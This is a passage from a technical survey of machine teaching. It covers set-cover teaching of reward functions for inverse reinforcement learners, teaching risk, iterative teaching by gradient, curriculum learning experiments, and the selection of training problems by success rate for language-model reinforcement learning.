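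For their comparison, Brown and Niekum removed the threshold and let the algorithm run until no demonstration reduced the estimated volume. It still stopped too early. One reason is that, with many features, the remaining set can be so small that random samples miss it. If the set takes up one millionth of the space, for instance, there is a 90 percent chance that none of 100,000 samples lands in it, and the algorithm then stops as if nothing were left to teach.

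Ties cause the other failure. If two actions in a state are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the learner gets two inequalities that together force an equality. The weights that satisfy an equality form a flat slice with no volume, so the estimated uncertainty drops to zero even though the slice may still contain very different rewards. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, the algorithm reports complete certainty although the demonstrations don't show how red and grey cells compare in value.

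### Covering the half-spaces

Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, *Set Cover Optimal Teaching* (SCOT), does not measure volume. It lists the half-spaces that define the equivalence class and looks for demonstrations that establish all of them:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true reward, and the feature counts that follow from each action in each state.
2. Write down a half-space for every comparison between an optimal action and an alternative.
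3. Remove the redundant half-spaces. In the six-cell grid, "grey is no better than white" is redundant because it follows from the other two inequalities. A linear program checks each half-space to see whether the rest already imply it.
4. Generate demonstrations from every possible starting state, and record which of the remaining half-spaces each one establishes.
5. Choose the demonstration that establishes the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

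Steps 4 and 5 are the greedy method for set cover described earlier, with half-spaces in place of wrong hypotheses. The algorithm does not need to run the learner. Its lesson is meant to work for any learner that considers only rewards satisfying the inequalities, as a classical teaching set works for any consistent learner. If we know how a learner chooses among the remaining rewards, it might need fewer demonstrations, just as an SVM needs only two points.

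Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, using single state-action pairs as demonstrations. They gave each lesson to an IRL learner and checked how often its policy took a wrong action:

| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume minimisation, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
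| Volume minimisation, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume minimisation, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.67% | 0.97 |
| Random demonstrations | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

SCOT is far faster and more accurate than volume minimisation, but it uses twice as many demonstrations. Random lessons about as long as SCOT's also do better than volume minimisation, so part of the improvement comes from length alone, and the older algorithm's main weakness here is that it stops too soon. Choosing the demonstrations well, instead of at random, cuts wrong actions from 10.1 percent to 0.67 percent. The policy loss of the random lessons is already low, which suggests that most of the remaining mistakes reduce the reward only slightly.

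When redundant half-spaces were not removed, SCOT's lessons grew to 66.7 pairs and took 12.4 seconds to compute, with almost the same accuracy.

### How close SCOT comes to the shortest lesson

Brown and Niekum present SCOT as a "(1 − 1/e)-approximation" to the smallest set of demonstrations, for learners that assume the demonstrations contain no errors. Their proof only cites two classic papers on submodular functions. But the greedy method has that guarantee when the number of demonstrations is fixed in advance. SCOT keeps adding demonstrations until it has covered everything, so only the logarithmic guarantee given earlier applies.

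The difference matters because a constant factor would be a much stronger guarantee. Even the most generous reading, that SCOT's lesson is at most 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times as long as the shortest, fails for set cover in general. Suppose there are 30 half-spaces, and two demonstrations cover 15 each, with no overlap. Four other demonstrations cover 16, 8, 4 and 2, also with no overlap, and half of each one's half-spaces come from each of the first two demonstrations. The greedy method starts with the 16. The first two demonstrations then have only seven uncovered half-spaces each, so it takes the 8, and then the 4 and the 2 in the same way. It therefore uses four demonstrations instead of two. With 62 half-spaces the same pattern gives five instead of two, and the ratio keeps growing as the pattern is extended. Lessons for real MDPs may not have this structure, but the proof doesn't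 rule it out.

The fixed-budget guarantee applies to a SCOT lesson that ends early, but it doesn't limit the policy loss, because the lesson may not yet have covered the one inequality that keeps the agent out of a heavily penalized cell.

### A yardstick for learners that ask

A learner can also choose its own demonstrations by asking the expert what to do from a particular state, which is called *active IRL*. A teacher who knows the reward should need no more demonstrations than a learner who doesn't, so Brown and Niekum use SCOT to judge how good the learner's questions are.

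They tested three strategies on 100 random 10×10 grids with ten features, where each answer was an optimal trajectory of 20 steps. In the first strategy, the learner asks about the state where it is least sure which action is best. In the second, it asks for the trajectory it expects to change its beliefs the most. In the third, it asks about the state where its current policy risks the greatest loss in a near-worst case. Early on, all three did about equally well. Later, the first did no better than asking at random, while the third came close to SCOT.

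This suggests that better questions could improve results only a little in problems of this kind. But SCOT is only an approximate benchmark. Its lessons may be longer than necessary, so a learner that matches it could still be some way from the best possible sequence.

### Other kinds of feedback

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, which Brown co-wrote, compares demonstrations with three other ways to teach a reward. In a *comparison*, the teacher says which of two trajectories is better. In a *correction*, the teacher replaces the learner's trajectory with a better one from the same starting state. In an *emergency stop*, the teacher halts the learner partway, which implies that staying put is better than carrying on. If the teacher makes no mistakes, every kind of feedback gives the learner inequalities of the same form as before, so one can compare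 how much of the space of rewards each kind rules out.

In a small grid with two features, five demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, followed by five comparisons, five corrections and five stops. The order was the same for every amount of feedback tested, from one piece to 20, although comparisons did nearly as well as demonstrations by 15. A demonstration does well because it ranks the chosen action above every alternative in every state along the way, whereas a piece of any other kind of feedback gives only one inequality.

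With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest set of possible reward functions, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Demonstrations show only that the best trajectory beats the others, so the learner can't use them to rank two bad ones. In the six-cell grid, the learner can't tell from demonstrations whether the penalty for the grey cell is 3 or 100.

Comparisons between routes can narrow down the cost of the grey cell. Suppose a white cell costs 1 and the grey cell costs 5, so the short route from the top right, through the grey cell, costs 6.31. A roundabout route that spends nine steps on white cells costs 6.13, and one that spends ten costs 6.51. The teacher prefers the nine-step route to the short one, and the short one to the ten-step route. From these two answers, the learner can work out that the grey cell costs between 4.8 and 5.2 times as much as a white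 one. No demonstration would include any of these three routes, because none of them is optimal.

The paper proves that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller set than any of the other three kinds of feedback. The proof assumes that at least one comparison adds something the other kind of feedback doesn't already imply, which excludes some very simple environments.

### Why one environment may not be enough

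The grey cell's exact penalty doesn't affect the right policy in the six-cell grid, so a teacher who only wants to teach that policy can ignore it. But the penalty matters if the learner later has to act somewhere else. On a larger map where the detour is much longer, a learner that estimates the penalty at 3 would walk through the grey cell, while one that estimates it at 100 would go around.

Comparisons solve this problem, but some ambiguity remains whatever feedback the teacher gives. In the simplest case, the map has no lava, so no feedback on that map can show how bad lava is. The learner could believe that lava is harmless, or even desirable, and still agree with everything the teacher said. The same ambiguity arises when a feature is present but every trajectory contains the same amount of it.

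*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching* states this as a theorem about two environments with the same true reward. If the difference in feature counts between some pair of trajectories in the second environment is not a weighted sum of such differences from the first, then some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not all feedback from the second. This reward is built from a direction in weight space that affects no comparison in the first environment but does affect one in the second. Adding enough of this direction to the true weights reverses the teacher's preference in that comparison and leaves every preference in the first environment unchanged.

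Even when the theorem's condition doesn't hold, the layout affects how much demonstrations can teach. The paper reports equivalence classes for 200 random six-cell grids, each computed using every optimal demonstration. Some layouts narrowed the possible rewards to a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger set.

A teacher who wants the reward to carry over to new places therefore has to choose environments as well as feedback. The paper's method, *Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching* (HSCOT), first lists every distinct inequality that feedback in the available environments could establish. It then greedily picks environments until feedback in them could establish all of them, and finally picks feedback within those environments until it has covered every inequality.

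The experiments used two kinds of small world, 6×6 grids and maps with lava, where the four features included distance to the goal and contact with lava. Each kind had 50 environments with the same true reward, ten of which were held out to test the learner. The whole procedure ran ten times with different random seeds. The baseline picked the same number of pieces of feedback at random across the environments.

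HSCOT's lessons produced no loss on the held-out grids with any of the four kinds of feedback, and almost none on the lava maps. Random feedback did worse in every case. Stops were the weakest kind of feedback, even for HSCOT. In one set of 50 lava maps, they left an average loss of 0.188, while the other three kinds left none. Stops also required the most environments on the lava maps, an average of 12.0 compared with 5.5 for demonstrations.

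The paper attributes these results mainly to the choice of environments. But the random baseline also chose its feedback badly within each environment, so the experiment doesn't show how much each stage contributes. A comparison with a teacher that greedily picked feedback from all the environments at once would better test whether selecting environments first helps.

The results also depend on favourable conditions. The worlds are small, the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, and the teacher is a program that knows the true reward and never makes a mistake. The held-out environments come from the same source as the teaching environments. The paper names continuous environments and noisy human feedback as the next steps.

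### When the learner can't see what matters

The methods so far assume that the teacher and the learner use the same features. But a human driver may notice whether a pedestrian looks distracted, while a car has only cameras and distance sensors. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a learner that lacks some of the features on which the true reward depends. This is worse than the mismatched measurements described earlier, where both descriptions contained the same information, so the teacher could translate between them.

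They show that the optimal policy can then be the wrong one to demonstrate. For example, a corridor might have five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell, and it tries to match how often the teacher is there. The optimal policy is to go right and then move back and forth between the last two cells. But going left and moving between the first two cells gives the same visits to the middle cell. A learner that sees the optimal policy may therefore learn to go left instead, averaging −0.75 per step rather than 0.75.

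If the teacher can't control whether the learner picks the demonstrated policy or its mirror image, it can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy, which goes to the middle and then moves between the third and fourth cells. The learner might still pick the mirror image, but that averages only −0.25 per step.

Haug and colleagues measure the problem with a number ρ between 0 and 1, which they call the *teaching risk*. This is a narrower use of the term than in the general teaching problem. They scale the true weights w\* to length 1 and define

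ρ = the largest value of w\*·v, over all vectors v of length at most 1 that the learner cannot detect.

A vector is undetectable if adding it to the feature counts changes nothing that the learner observes. In the corridor, the only cell the learner can recognise has a reward of 0, so it can't recognise any cell that affects the total reward, and ρ = 1. ρ would fall to 0.77 if the learner could also recognise the rightmost cell, and to 0.45 if it could recognise both ends.

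When the learner matches the demonstrated policy in everything it can see, its total reward differs from that policy's by at most ρ times the distance between their true feature counts. A small ρ therefore guarantees that a good demonstration leads to good behaviour. In the experiments, learners often did well even when ρ was large, especially when there was little discounting, because then it was enough to find any cell with a high reward, even a distant one.

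Since demonstrations can't reduce ρ, Haug and colleagues let the teacher add features too. This could mean installing a sensor in a car or pointing out something a person had overlooked. The teacher has to choose from a fixed list of features, because otherwise it could add the true reward itself. In each round it adds the feature that lowers ρ the most and then demonstrates the task.

In 100 random grids with 100 underlying features and a list of 70 that the teacher could add, the method based on ρ clearly beat adding features at random. Simulating the learner with each candidate feature did slightly better, but it was much slower and required knowing the learner's algorithm, whereas the ρ method requires knowing only what the learner can't see.

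### Teaching several learners at once

With the ridge regression learners described earlier, a teacher could bring a mixed class arbitrarily close to the target by adding examples. Lopes and Melo show that more examples may not achieve this when the learners have different abilities.

In their example, two learners start with the same two options. The first option leads for certain to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The second leads to another choice, from which the learner can reach a place that gives 2 per step. The first learner can always take the second option. The second learner often fails when it tries, but it stays where it is and can try again. If its attempts succeed 5 percent of the time and γ = 0.9, aiming for the larger reward is worth 16.2 to the first learner but only 5.6 to the second. The smaller reward is worth 9 to both, so only the first learner should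 aim for the larger one.

The teacher can't show both learners the same action at the start, because it would be wrong for one of them. If the teacher leaves that state out, the learners see only that the place with a reward of 2 is better than an alternative with no reward. That isn't enough for either to choose correctly at the start. More demonstrations don't help, since the remaining states offer no meaningful choice.

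Lopes and Melo conclude that a shared lesson exists if and only if the learners have the same optimal policy. Having the same optimal policy is sufficient, because the teacher can then demonstrate the best action in every state, but it is not necessary. For example, suppose that going left at a junction leads to a warm room and going right leads to a cold one with no exit. To stay in the warm room, one learner must press a red button and the other a blue one, and pressing the wrong button sends them to the cold room. Their optimal policies differ, but the teacher can show both of them going left at the junction. Each learner infers that the warm room is better and works out which button to press.

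Lopes and Melo use a construction much like this one to prove that the same demonstration can lead two learners to different policies. Both policies are right here, though Lopes and Melo treat the difference as an obstacle. As the city driver illustrated, the advantage of IRL is that learners who have inferred the goal can each pursue it in their own way. A shared lesson fails when the states in which the learners agree don't reveal enough about the reward.

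Their algorithm shows the whole class any demonstrations that suit everyone and gives the remaining demonstrations individually. They measure effort as the number of demonstrated state-action pairs divided by the number of states, added up over the lessons. In randomly generated problems with two learners, the algorithm lowered the effort from 1.67 for separate lessons to 1.17, and both learners still learned optimal policies. In a model of teaching addition, where one learner can remember the carried digit and the other has to write it down, the algorithm did not reduce the effort, because the two methods go through completely different steps.

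## Putting examples in order: sequential teaching and curriculum learning

The order of the examples makes no difference to a learner that fits them all at once. Ridge regression depends only on sums over the data, and a consistent learner ends up with the same version space whatever the order. But many learners, including neural networks, adjust their parameters a little after each example or small batch, so the effect of an example depends on what came before it.

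The standard procedure is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). After each example, a learner with parameters w takes a small step that reduces its loss on that example:

w′ = w − ηg,

where η is the step size and the gradient g points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the learner predicts wx and its loss is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², then g = (wx − y)x.

Suppose w starts at 0, η is 0.5, and the examples are (1, 1) and (1, 2). Showing (1, 1) first moves w to 0.5, and (1, 2) then moves it to 1.25. In the opposite order, (1, 2) moves w to 1, and (1, 1) leaves it there because the learner already predicts that label correctly. Least squares gives 1.5 in either order.

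These two examples imply different slopes. If all the labels come from the same slope, each example multiplies the learner's error by 1 − ηx², and the order of the examples doesn't matter. With more than one parameter, the order usually matters even when all the labels come from the same parameters, because each example corrects the error in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the error left by the earlier examples.

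### Choosing the next example

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, work out which example a teacher should show next if it knows the target w\*, the learner's current parameters and its update rule. They expand the squared distance to the target after one step:

‖w′ − w\*‖² = ‖w − w\*‖² − 2η(w − w\*)·g + η²‖g‖².

The teacher can't change the current distance, so it picks the example that minimizes the sum of the other two terms. Liu and colleagues call (w − w\*)·g the example's *usefulness*, because it measures how far the step goes towards the target. They call ‖g‖² its *difficulty*, because an example the learner gets badly wrong produces a large gradient. Difficulty counts against an example because a large step can overshoot or go off to one side.

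Suppose the learner starts at 0, the target is 1, the step size is 0.1, and the teacher labels truthfully, so that y = x. The gradient is then −x², the usefulness is x² and the difficulty is x⁴. After one step, the squared distance is

1 − 0.2x² + 0.01x⁴,

which is zero when x² = 10. A single example at x = √10, or about 3.16, takes the learner exactly to the target. With x = 1, each step removes only a tenth of the remaining error, and it takes 44 steps to come within 1 percent. With x = 5 the usefulness is higher than at √10, but the learner jumps to 2.5 and ends up further away than it started.

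A teacher limited to x = 1 could still finish in one step by using the false label 10. *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis* (2021) studies teachers that choose labels in this way. If the teacher can choose neither the input nor the label, every further decimal place of accuracy takes about 22 more steps. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of examples grows this slowly, in proportion to log(1/ε), for several common losses, provided the teacher can construct any input up to a certain length or rescale inputs from a pool that covers enough directions.

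The rule optimizes only one step ahead, so it may not find the best sequence. Checking every sequence is impractical, since a pool of 100 examples and 10 steps already gives 100¹⁰ of them. In principle, the rule could even be slower than showing random examples. Liu and colleagues give a condition that rules this out, and show that squared loss meets it when the teacher can use every input up to a given length.

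### Does the rule put easy examples first?

Liu and colleagues argue that their rule tends to start with easy examples and move on to hard ones. Early in training the gradients are large, so the difficulty term matters more. The usefulness term dominates once the learner is near the target.

This doesn't hold for every learner. With squared loss, truthful labels and inputs of length 1, usefulness and difficulty are the same number, the square of the learner's current prediction error. So for any step size below 2, the best example at every step is the one the learner gets most wrong.

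Logistic regression behaves more as they describe. If it starts with all its parameters at zero, it gives every example a 50 percent chance of either label, so all inputs of length 1 are equally difficult. The most useful one is the farthest from the target boundary, which is the clearest case. As the learner improves, clear cases produce almost no gradient, and the best choice moves towards the boundary. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the teacher started with clearly written 0s and 1s and gradually switched to more ambiguous ones.

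In experiments with ridge regression, logistic regression and an SVM, learners taught by this rule converged faster than learners using ordinary SGD, and faster than learners using SGD on only the examples the teacher had picked. Liu and colleagues conclude that the order of examples matters as well as their selection. However, the teacher can show the same example many times, so part of the gain could come from how often each example appears.

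The rule requires the learner's exact parameters, but an approximate version needs only the learner's predictions. For the losses in the paper, an example's usefulness is at least the learner's loss on it minus the target's loss, so the teacher can use that difference instead. Learning was slower with this version than with the full rule, but faster than with random examples when the teacher and learner described the inputs in the same way. When their descriptions differed, the approximate version worked poorly for the SVM.

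### Curriculum learning

The idea of starting with easy material is older than this rule. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, trace it in machine learning back to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 experiments, in which a network learned a simple grammar by "starting small". They also gave it a formal definition. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples that the learner should eventually master. At stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, the learner trains on

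Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) · P(z),

where the weight W_λ(z) lies between 0 and 1. The sequence is a *curriculum* if no example's weight ever falls, the variety of the examples (measured by entropy) keeps rising, and every weight is 1 at the end. In the simplest case, the learner starts with the easiest fifth of the data and the teacher keeps adding harder examples until the learner is training on everything.

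This definition doesn't include a target model or the learner's update rule. A curriculum designer usually has a fixed dataset, a difficulty score for each example, and a schedule for adding the harder ones. A machine teacher knows the target and has a model of the learner. The teacher may stop after two examples, whereas a curriculum always ends with the full dataset.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a network with three hidden layers that sorted small images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. They trained for up to 256 passes through the data, switching from the easy set to the full one at different points, and repeated each schedule with 20 random starts. Error on new images fell as the switch came later, up to pass 128, the latest they tried.

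The network trained with a curriculum had seen more distinct images than the baseline, which might have explained the result. Bengio and colleagues therefore trained another network on both sets mixed together. This network did better than the baseline but significantly worse than the best curriculum.

The gain was smaller in their language experiment. A network learned to predict the last word of five-word passages from Wikipedia. It began with passages using only the 5,000 most common words, and each pass added 5,000 more until the vocabulary reached 20,000. At the end, the average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78, compared with 2.83 without a curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, the correct word typically ranked about 16th instead of 17th.

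Bengio and colleagues suggest two reasons why a curriculum might help. A learner may waste less time on examples that are noisy or that it isn't ready for. A curriculum may also work like a *continuation method*, which solves a smoothed version of a problem first and uses its solution as the starting point for the original problem. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and starting with easy examples may lead training into a better one. This second reason doesn't apply to linear regression, whose loss has one valley, so any benefit there has to come from faster learning.

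### Hard for the target, or hard for the learner

An example can be hard in two ways, which *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (Weinshall, Cohen and Amir, 2018) separates for a linear regression learner trained with SGD. The paper defines difficulty as an example's loss under the best possible model, so a badly mislabelled example is hard even for a learner that has reached that model. The learner's current loss on an example also depends on what the learner has yet to learn.

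They prove that a learner makes less progress on average from more difficult examples. (The paper's abstract mistakenly states the opposite.) Among equally difficult examples, the learner makes more progress from those with a higher current loss, if the step size is small. A teacher should therefore look for examples that have a low loss for the target but a high loss for the learner.

The learner from the earlier example, with x = 1 and a step size of 0.1, shows why difficulty hurts. Suppose each label is too high or too low by an amount Ψ, with equal probability. If the learner is at distance D from the target, its expected squared distance after one step is

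0.81D² + 0.01Ψ².

A noisy example does the most harm at the end of training. At the start, when D = 1, a label error of Ψ = 1 means the squared distance falls to 0.82 instead of 0.81. Near the target, when D = 0.1, the same error makes the squared distance rise from 0.01 to 0.0181, when it should fall to 0.0081.

The theorem therefore favours easy examples throughout. Any case for introducing hard ones later must rest on other reasons, for example that they cover cases the easy ones leave out. If the hard examples are merely noisier, it may be better to show them first and finish with the clean ones. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) offers this as an intuition for why *anti-curricula*, which go from hard to easy, sometimes work best. In its model, where only a few of the inputs are relevant to the task, easy-first and hard-first training both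 beat random order in a sizeable range of settings. A curriculum has no benefit when most of the inputs are relevant.

Nobody knows the best possible model in advance, so Weinshall and colleagues estimated each example's difficulty with a second network already trained on a different task. In their experiments with image classifiers, the curriculum sped up learning, mostly at the start. It improved final accuracy only in some cases, such as when the task was hard or the network was small.

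### The order people choose

The two-point lesson for a threshold stays close to the boundary, while a curriculum starts with the clearest cases. *How Do Humans Teach*, by Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, tested which approach people prefer. In the study, 31 people taught a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of 31 objects along a ruler from least to most graspable and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then showed the robot as few of the photographs as they thought it needed. The participants did not know that the robot only followed their movements with its gaze and didn't learn anything.

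Nobody began near the boundary. Twenty people started with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. On average they used about eight examples, not two. Fourteen people alternated between the extremes and worked inwards, as in curriculum learning. Another 14 went roughly from one end of the ruler to the other, and three showed only graspable objects.

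Khan and colleagues argue that starting with extremes makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A robot might think that the label depends on an object's colour or weight, for example. In their model there are d features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and the correct rule is a threshold of ½ on the first. The learner picks at random from all the thresholds, on any feature, that fit the examples so far. Suppose the teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative one at b on the relevant feature, and pays no attention to the others. The learner's expected error is then

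[(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)],

where c is the total length of the intervals that remain possible on the irrelevant features, on average (d − 1)/3.

With ten features, c is about 3. Two examples right at the boundary leave almost no room for a threshold on the relevant feature, so the learner nearly always picks an irrelevant feature and is wrong half the time. Examples at 0 and 1 leave more room, which lowers the error to 44 percent. The best positions are about 0.06 and 0.94.

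Irrelevant features soon drop out, because a threshold on them is unlikely to keep fitting the labels by chance. The best positions then move inwards. With ten features and typical values of c, the positive example moves from 0.94 in the first pair to 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61 in the next three. The participants who alternated between the extremes narrowed the gap in a broadly similar way.

This explanation depends on how the learner guesses. Suppose it first picks one of the ten features at random and then picks a threshold on that feature that fits the examples. Then boundary examples no longer make the relevant feature less likely, and they give an error of 45 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for extreme examples. The model also doesn't explain the 14 people who went from one end to the other. And because the robot never learned, the experiment shows which order people choose, but not which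 order works best.

### Demonstrations in order

The inverse reinforcement learning lessons described earlier were complete sets of demonstrations that together identified the behavioural equivalence class. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) instead teach a learner that updates its reward function after every demonstration. The learner compares the demonstration's feature counts with those of its own policy from the same starting point. If its policy would drive over three cells of grass and the demonstration avoids grass, the difference is 3, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the weight on grass by 0.3.

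This difference is the gradient, so the teacher can use the rule from *Iterative Machine Teaching* unchanged. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that a teacher who knows everything about the learner needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to bring the learner's total reward within ε of the teacher's. This requires that the learner can represent a good enough reward function and that the available demonstrations can push its weights in nearly the right directions.

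They also describe a teacher that doesn't know how the learner updates. It tests the learner from time to time, looks for a starting point where the learner's behaviour earns a very different reward from the teacher's, and gives a demonstration from there. They compared the methods in a simple driving simulator with 40 stretches of road, divided into eight types, with hazards including stones, grass and pedestrians. The learner could already handle four of the types. The teacher with full knowledge brought the learner's weights to the target fastest, but the teacher that relied on tests was still much faster than one that chose demonstrations at random.

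The teacher that relied on tests failed when the learner couldn't represent the target. In another version of the simulator, driving in a restricted lane earned a reward unless police were present, and a learner with a linear reward function couldn't express this exception. The teacher kept demonstrating that lane because the learner kept getting it wrong. The learner did worse overall than it would have with random demonstrations, which covered the other roads.

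Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, turn the two kinds of difficulty into a method that needs neither the update rule nor the true reward. They define a demonstration's difficulty for a policy as 1 divided by the probability that the policy would take all the demonstrated actions. The teacher picks the demonstration with the largest ratio

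(difficulty for the learner) / (difficulty for the teacher).

Suppose a demonstration consists of two actions, each of which the teacher would take with probability 0.9. If the learner would take them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, the ratio of the teacher's probability of producing the demonstration to the learner's is 0.81/0.05, or 16.2. If the learner would take each with probability 0.8, the ratio is only 1.3, because the learner has little left to learn from that demonstration.

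They prove that when IRL learners of this kind take small steps, their expected progress rises with difficulty for the learner and falls with difficulty for the teacher, much as Weinshall and colleagues found for linear regression. The number of demonstrations needed is again on the order of log(1/ε). An approximate version of the argument covers learners that copy actions directly instead of inferring a reward.

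In a similar driving simulator, averaged over ten runs, this method taught faster than random demonstrations or versions that used only one of the two difficulties. It did about as well as the earlier method based on tests, which requires the true reward. It also beat the teacher with full knowledge of the learner. That teacher tries to move the learner towards one particular set of parameters, but the learner's reward function here was nonlinear, so moving straight towards those parameters didn't always improve its driving.

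The method also beat SCOT, the set cover algorithm, but that comparison is less informative. SCOT's lessons are for learners that keep every inequality they have seen, but this learner takes only a small step after each demonstration and may need to see it again. After SCOT's lesson ended, the experiment filled the remaining time with random demonstrations.

The teacher begins with the skills the learner lacks and goes back to a familiar type of road only if the learner gets worse at it, so the learner doesn't get an easy-to-hard sequence.

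In another experiment, a neural network learned to find short routes through grids, and a hand-made score replaced the teacher's measure of difficulty. Ordering examples by both this score and the learner's difficulty again beat random order, but using the learner's difficulty alone did about as well.

### Do curricula improve trained models?

By 2020, some studies had found that easy-first training helped, and others that hard-first training did. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out why the results differed. They scored each image by how reliably networks trained on other images classified it correctly. They tried 180 schedules for adding images to the training set, each in easy-first, hard-first and random order.

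With so many schedules, the best one will look good partly by luck, so Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three, and compared the best curriculum with the best group. No order gave a statistically significant improvement on two standard sets of small images when training lasted the equivalent of 100 passes through the data. Random order with a growing training set did as well as easy-first order, so any small benefit came from the set's changing size.

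Easy-first order did help when training was very short, equivalent to one or five passes through the data. It also helped when some of the labels were wrong, probably because mislabelled images look hard and so are shown late. Hard-first order did not help in either case.

Networks also learned the images in much the same order from one ordinary training run to the next, even though the data was presented in random order. This may partly explain why an explicit curriculum added so little.

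Theory also suggests that a curriculum may not help when the noise is large. In the small networks that *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) analyses, a curriculum beats random order over a range of conditions, but large noise makes the task so complex that the network doesn't find the relevant inputs within the training time.

### Ordering text for language models

Language models usually see each piece of text only once during pretraining, which resembles the short training runs in which Wu and colleagues found a benefit. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) reports the largest controlled comparison here. They trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, or word fragments. Every run used the same passages, either shuffled or sorted by how early in life people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs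 are.

When models with up to 160 million parameters were trained in random order, the loss began to rise late in training and the output layer showed signs of degenerating. The sorted runs largely avoided this. At 410 million parameters the difference had mostly disappeared. Elgaar and Amiri don't regard their 1-billion-parameter runs, which compared only random order and verb variety, as evidence of a lasting benefit. In shorter runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens, the problem didn't appear and all the orders looked similar.

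The effects on grammar were mixed. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by an average of about 9 percentage points across models with up to 410 million parameters, but the largest of these models did not improve. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to difficulty. Sorting by word frequency put a lot of computer code at the beginning and more ordinary web text at the end, so the sorted runs also differed from the random ones in when the model saw each source. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its advantage in accuracy, which shows that the direction matters, but it also reversed the order of the sources.

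*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found more support for curricula in shorter runs. According to Elgaar and Amiri, its main models had 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and trained on 10 and 20 billion tokens. It also tested whether the benefit came from the order or from leaving out the hardest text. In three of its curricula, performance peaked before the end of training. For each, the experimenters shuffled the text the model had seen up to the peak and trained a new model on it. The new models beat ordinary random training, so leaving out the hardest text helped by itself, but the ordered versions did better still.

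That comparison probably overstates the effect of order. The experimenters chose the stopping point because the ordered model did best there, and the shuffled model had no such advantage. Wu and colleagues designed their baseline to correct for this kind of luck. A similar correction here would be to test both models at several stopping points and compare their best results.

### Choosing problems by success rate

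Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2009 that a learner should concentrate on examples near the limit of its abilities. This idea has become common in reinforcement learning for language models. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If a problem is so easy that every attempt succeeds, or so hard that every attempt fails, no attempt scores above average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

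With eight attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99 percent for a problem the model solves half the time, 57 percent for one it solves one time in ten, and 8 percent for one it solves one time in a hundred. Problems with a success rate near one half therefore waste the least computation.

Measuring a success rate also takes attempts, and the rate changes as the model learns. Some methods keep a running estimate for each problem. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a second model to predict how much the scores will vary on a problem, even one the learner hasn't tried.

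An estimated success rate near one half can also be misleading, because the agent may be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. Suppose the evidence leaves it equally likely that the true rate is 2 percent or 98 percent. The average is 50 percent, but the chance of seeing both successes and failures in eight attempts is only 15 percent. *TSBPO* (2026), a method for training agents on multi-step tasks, therefore calculates this chance for each plausible rate and then averages the results, instead of averaging the rates first.

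A problem that a model solves half the time still may not be worth practising, because it could be a type of puzzle unrelated to the problems used to evaluate the model. *Actor-Curator* (2026) defines the goal of problem selection as maximising expected reward on a fixed set of evaluation problems, which makes it a teaching problem whose risk is measured on a test set.

*MATCH* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, found that training only on problems of medium difficulty can be too narrow. Its method combines problems near the model's limit with a small number of the hardest ones. Overall accuracy was 5.4 to 8.0 percentage points higher than with three simpler rules: using only problems near the limit, only those below the average score, or only those above it. On one level of the test, leaving out the hardest problems reduced accuracy from 62.6 to 43.5 percent. None of the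 three rules was random sampling, so the comparison doesn't show that the method is better than no curriculum.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) sets up a more demanding comparison. All its methods use the same learner and training procedure, and the alternatives include choosing tasks uniformly at random and selecting them with success-rate limits of 10 and 90 percent. When there is a single target task, another alternative is to use the whole training budget on that task. A curriculum could beat random selection and still do worse than this, because training on easier tasks leaves fewer steps for the target.

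## Teaching a learner that knows it is being taught

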